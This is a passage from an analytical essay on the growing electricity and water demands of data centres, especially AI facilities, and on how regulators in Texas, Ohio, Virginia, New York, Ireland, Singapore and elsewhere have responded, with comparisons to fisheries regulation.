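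ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, sorted the requests in September. According to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*, it excluded 373 projects totalling 302 gigawatts from its first group study and put only 204 projects, totalling 66 gigawatts, in the top tier. Even the top-tier projects would raise peak demand by about 70% if they all drew full power at once.

Tap water is a priced good too, but it comes from a river or aquifer that is a shared resource. In much of Texas, landowners may pump almost as much groundwater as they like from under their own land. A data centre with its own well there can draw on a shared aquifer with few limits, much as another boat can fish a shared bay.

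### How much electricity data centres use

Data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024, according to Down To Earth's *Energy demand for data centres to double by 2030, AI biggest driver*, and 485 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA. That is a 17% rise, compared with an average of about 12% a year since 2017. The IEA raised its projection for 2030 from 945 TWh in its 2025 report to 950 TWh in the next one. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees \$4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026) reports that the agency's latest outlook, from November 2026, puts the figure at 1,000 TWh.

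These totals include data centres that stream films and store photographs. The November outlook attributes about 75% of the growth through 2030 to facilities built for AI. The IEA's previous report projected that electricity use at such facilities would triple between 2025 and 2030. If both projections are right, AI facilities used roughly 180 TWh in 2025, a little over a third of the total. Their electricity use also grew by 50% that year, so they probably accounted for most of the year's increase.

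Data centres use a small share of the world's electricity, about 1.5% in 2025 and a projected 3% in 2030, but their demand is very unevenly spread. The United States used 45% of the data centre total in 2024, and nearly half of American capacity is in five regional clusters, according to the IEA. In Ireland, data centres used 22% of metered electricity in 2024, according to the national statistics office. The IEA expects data centres to account for almost half of the growth in electricity demand to 2030 in the United States and more than half in Japan.

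Proposals are even more concentrated. According to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*, 140 proposed data centres in Britain could together need 50 gigawatts, which is 5 gigawatts more than the country's peak demand. As in Texas, most of these will probably never be built.

### What efficiency explains

Let $e$ be the energy for an AI task of fixed difficulty and $Q$ the amount of AI work, counted in such tasks. AI's total electricity use is then $E=eQ$. In 2025, on the IEA's figures, $e$ fell to a tenth or less and $E$ rose by half, so

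$$Q\ \text{rose by a factor of at least}\ \frac{1.5}{0.1}=15.$$

Major AI companies reported only three times as many active users, so most of the increase came from heavier use by each user and from work such as training new models. Simple questions use little electricity. The IEA calculates that if short AI queries replaced every ordinary internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, under 1% of what data centres use.

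Rebound can explain some of the fifteenfold rise in AI work. Later studies of cloud computing found elasticities of 0.5 to 0.94, so if the price of a task fell tenfold, as its energy use did, use would increase between three- and ninefold. Better models and companies building ahead of demand would most likely account for a further increase of roughly two- to fivefold. Amazon's 2013 elasticity of 1.2 would explain the whole rise, but it comes from a much younger market. On the later estimates, if prices hadn't responded to efficiency, AI work would still have grown roughly two- to fivefold in 2025, but its electricity use would have fallen by more than half.

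### Water in one town

Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centres consumed about 66 billion litres of water on site in 2023. The power plants that supplied them consumed about twelve times as much, often in other river basins. American farmers withdraw more than 2,000 times the on-site amount for irrigation.

The national total doesn't show how heavy water use can be in single places. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. The city went to court to keep the figure secret before releasing it. Bloomberg journalists found in 2025 that about two thirds of the American data centres built or planned since 2022 were in areas of high water stress.

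A 100-megawatt data centre that runs at full power and evaporates 1.8 litres per kilowatt-hour, a common figure for evaporative cooling, consumes about 1.6 million cubic metres of water a year. Farmers in western Kansas use about that much to irrigate 400 hectares of corn. One more user of that size would add little to demand in an irrigated county, but a small town's waterworks might be unable to supply it on a hot August afternoon. Operators can cool with air or sealed loops of liquid instead, which saves water on site but usually takes more electricity.

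Regulators often lack water-use figures for even a single basin. In September 2026, the Texas governor, Greg Abbott, ordered the state's water board to enforce its reporting rules on data centres and pursue past failures to report, according to National Law Review's *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting* (2026). The state had apparently been planning its water supply without knowing how much water some data centres used.

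### What governments have done

The table lists some of the main responses. All except the European reporting rule apply to new projects and largely leave existing data centres alone.

| Place | Measure | Does it bind? | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Halt on new data centres, 2019 to January 2022 | Yes | Companies built in Johor, Malaysia |
| Ireland | Stricter connection criteria from November 2021, and a duty to provide generation or storage from December 2025 | Yes | Few new sites around Dublin, but existing ones kept growing |
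| European Union | Yearly reports on energy and water, from September 2024 | Yes, but without a limit on use | More data, with many gaps |
| Ohio (the utility AEP Ohio) | Minimum payments for large data centres, July 2025 | Yes | Requests fell from 30 to 13 gigawatts |
| Virginia (the utility Dominion) | Minimum payments for large users, which regulators approved in November 2025 | From January 2027 | Too early to tell |
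| New York | Halt on new data centres above 50 megawatts for up to a year, July 2026 | Yes, temporarily | A stricter bill is on its way to the governor |
| Texas | Pause on grid approvals, August 2026 | Yes, temporarily | No public sign of its end by 28 November |
| Texas | Pause on state permits, September 2026 | Not since November | The state is issuing permits again |
| Oakland, California | 45-day halt on approvals, October 2026 | Yes, briefly | Other Californian cities took similar steps |
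| New Mexico | Moratorium, perhaps for 18 months | Not yet | Legislators meet in January 2027 |

Ohio has the clearest result. The utility AEP Ohio stopped accepting new data centres in March 2023 because it was running out of transmission capacity. Under the tariff that regulators approved in July 2025, a large new data centre pays for at least 85% of the power it books, even if it uses less. Requests then fell by more than half. Developers had presumably been booking capacity they didn't expect to use, and stopped once they had to pay for it.

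Texas acted more abruptly. On 3 August 2026, Abbott ordered an audit of all data centres waiting to connect to the state's grid (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). ERCOT delayed its first group study and stopped letting data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more switch on. This pause didn't cover factories or data centres already running. Industry leaders welcomed the audit, and policy watchers doubted that it would slow growth much (Cobler, 2026, *Data center audit lacks specifics even as Gov. Abbott, industry leaders tout*). The industry's support may mean that the audit places little burden on it, but serious developers also benefit when a regulator clears speculative projects out of the queue.

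On 21 September, Abbott also halted state permits for data centres. FOX 26 Houston's *Gov. Abbott orders pause for all data centers* reports that developers had to disclose their expected use of power and water, their owners, and whether they would generate their own electricity. The permit halt ended in mid-November, before ERCOT finished its audit. ERCOT's findings are due on 10 December, and regulators plan to discuss them a week later. Regulators have also proposed a standard contract that would make large users pay for their own connections and commit to a minimum bill, but it isn't yet in force.

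New York's moratorium gives the state time to write rules that protect the environment and the grid, according to the Associated Press's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026). Maine's legislature had already passed a moratorium, but the governor vetoed it. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that fourteen state legislatures had introduced bills to restrict data centres by July. New York's legislators have since sent their governor a bill with strict permanent rules, which many upstate residents want her to sign, according to Dalban's *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (2026).

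Opinion moved fastest in New Mexico. When four legislators proposed a moratorium in July, colleagues called it "dead on arrival", according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). By September it was part of the winning candidate's platform for governor. Micaela Lara Cadena, one of the four, worries that recent supporters who had backed a giant data centre for Oracle and OpenAI will weaken the resulting rules. In September, California's governor signed seven laws that mainly require disclosure, studies and protection for the grid. Cities there wanted more. La Nación's *California cities pull the plug on data centers* reports that campaigners counted at least 26 local bans, moratoria or resolutions that councils had passed or proposed since June.

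A moratorium is much weaker than an enforced cap, because it stops new sites for a while but lets data centres that already have connections add more computers. In Ireland, data centres used 14% of metered electricity in 2021, when the regulator tightened the connection criteria, and 22% three years later, largely because companies were using capacity they had already contracted for. Singapore has come closest to a cap. After its moratorium ended, the government released new capacity in small batches and made companies compete for it on efficiency.

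### Moving away or building a gas plant

Singapore's halt is also the best example of projects moving elsewhere. The Malaysian state of Johor, across a narrow strait, went from having hardly any data centres to being one of Asia's fastest-growing markets. The IEA now expects data centres to account for as much as a fifth of Malaysia's growth in electricity demand to 2030. Johor's government also imposed limits, but only after several years of building. In late 2025, it stopped approving the kinds of data centre that use the most water.

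American companies sometimes need to go only a few kilometres to find looser rules. Elon Musk's company xAI installed gas turbines at its first data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, before it had air-pollution permits for them. For its second, it put turbines just over the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where regulators treated them as temporary equipment that could run for up to a year without a permit.

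Developers who can't wait for a grid connection increasingly plan their own gas plants. The IEA estimated that 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas plants might power data centres by 2030, mostly in the United States, and found from satellite images that builders had started work on about a fifth of the American projects. These plants are expensive because developers have to install 30 to 70% more capacity than they use. They need the extra capacity because AI computers can change their power draw by more than half within a second, and because a site without a grid connection needs spare generators.

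By November, American developers had planned about 180 gigawatts of gas plants for data centres, according to Common Dreams' *Driven by US and China, Planet-Heating Emissions From Data Centers*. Running 60% of the time, these plants would produce about 950 TWh a year, nearly as much as the IEA expects all the world's data centres to use in 2030. Most of them will therefore probably never be built, but even a quarter would add substantially to fossil-fuel use.

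Rules meant to protect the grid can encourage this. Ireland now requires a large new data centre to provide generation or storage that matches its demand. It must also cover 80% of its yearly use with new Irish renewable power, but it has six years to do so. In Texas, the permit halt briefly blocked new gas plants for data centres as well as the data centres themselves. Since November, developers there have again been able to get air permits for gas plants, but they may still be unable to connect to the grid, which makes generating power on site more attractive. There are no figures yet on how many have done this.

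### Two to five years

The delay between recognition and a binding rule has been much shorter than for fish or whales. The median for the five older cases was 22 years. ERCOT created a special process for large users in March 2022, and a little over three years later, in June 2025, Texas passed a law that makes new ones cut their consumption in a grid emergency. AEP Ohio stopped taking new data centres, and its customers faced binding payments two years and four months later. Dominion warned developers in northern Virginia in July 2022 that it could not connect them on time, and its new terms start in January 2027, four and a half years later.

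The result depends on the starting date. American data centres' electricity use began to climb around 2017, and counting from then, Texas took eight years to adopt a rule. This comparison, like the earlier one, also leaves out places that still have no rule. A requirement that users promise to pay for power lines is easier to pass than a limit on the total catch, since the users can afford it and nobody has to stop working.

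### Why data centres are easier to govern than cod

Data centres are easy to find and can't move once they are built. The IEA tracks 93 large AI sites by satellite, so it could watch their capacity grow tenfold in two years to 17 gigawatts, according to Asianet Newsable. About 80% of the world's data-centre capacity is in China, the United States and the European Union, according to Mint's *US, China lead AI expansion*, so three authorities could regulate most of it. Nearly every site also needs a connection from a utility that can refuse it, whereas fishing crews don't depend on a supplier for access to the fish.

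The harm from data centres is unusually easy to notice as well. Voters see a higher electricity bill within months, whereas farmers in Punjab may pump for decades before their wells fail. A strained grid also recovers as soon as the extra demand stops. For these reasons, quick rules on data centres are weak evidence of how soon governments would limit fishing by autonomous boats.

Emissions are a much harder test, and the response has been weaker. The IEA expects data centres' emissions to rise by 70% by 2030. By then, gas will supply about 60% of the electricity for data centres in the United States, coal about half in China, and renewables around 70% in the European Union. A town that turns a data centre away protects its own water and power lines, but this doesn't reduce emissions if the same data centre is built elsewhere.

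Building a data centre in Texas instead of Europe can increase total emissions. A 500-megawatt data centre running all year uses about 4.4 TWh. Generating that electricity on an average European grid emits about 0.9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, which the European cap should in principle offset by forcing other companies to emit less. With its own gas plant in Texas, the same data centre would emit about 1.8 million tonnes, with no cap to offset them. In November, a bill that would limit environmental reviews for data centres and fossil-fuel projects advanced in the US Congress with the support of 14 Democrats, according to Common Dreams.

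Supply chains cross borders too. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and a turbine that goes to a Texan data centre isn't available to a country that wants to replace a coal plant. A local moratorium doesn't apply to the mines and factories that supply the chips and transformers.

Shortages have slowed data centres at least as much as rules have. Memory chips, advanced chip packaging and power equipment are all scarce, and the IEA cites these shortages as a reason it does not project faster growth. The shortages have given regulators time, as slow boats once did in the cod fishery. If AI and robots made turbines, transformers and chips quick to build, a three-year delay in regulation would allow far more new demand than it does now.
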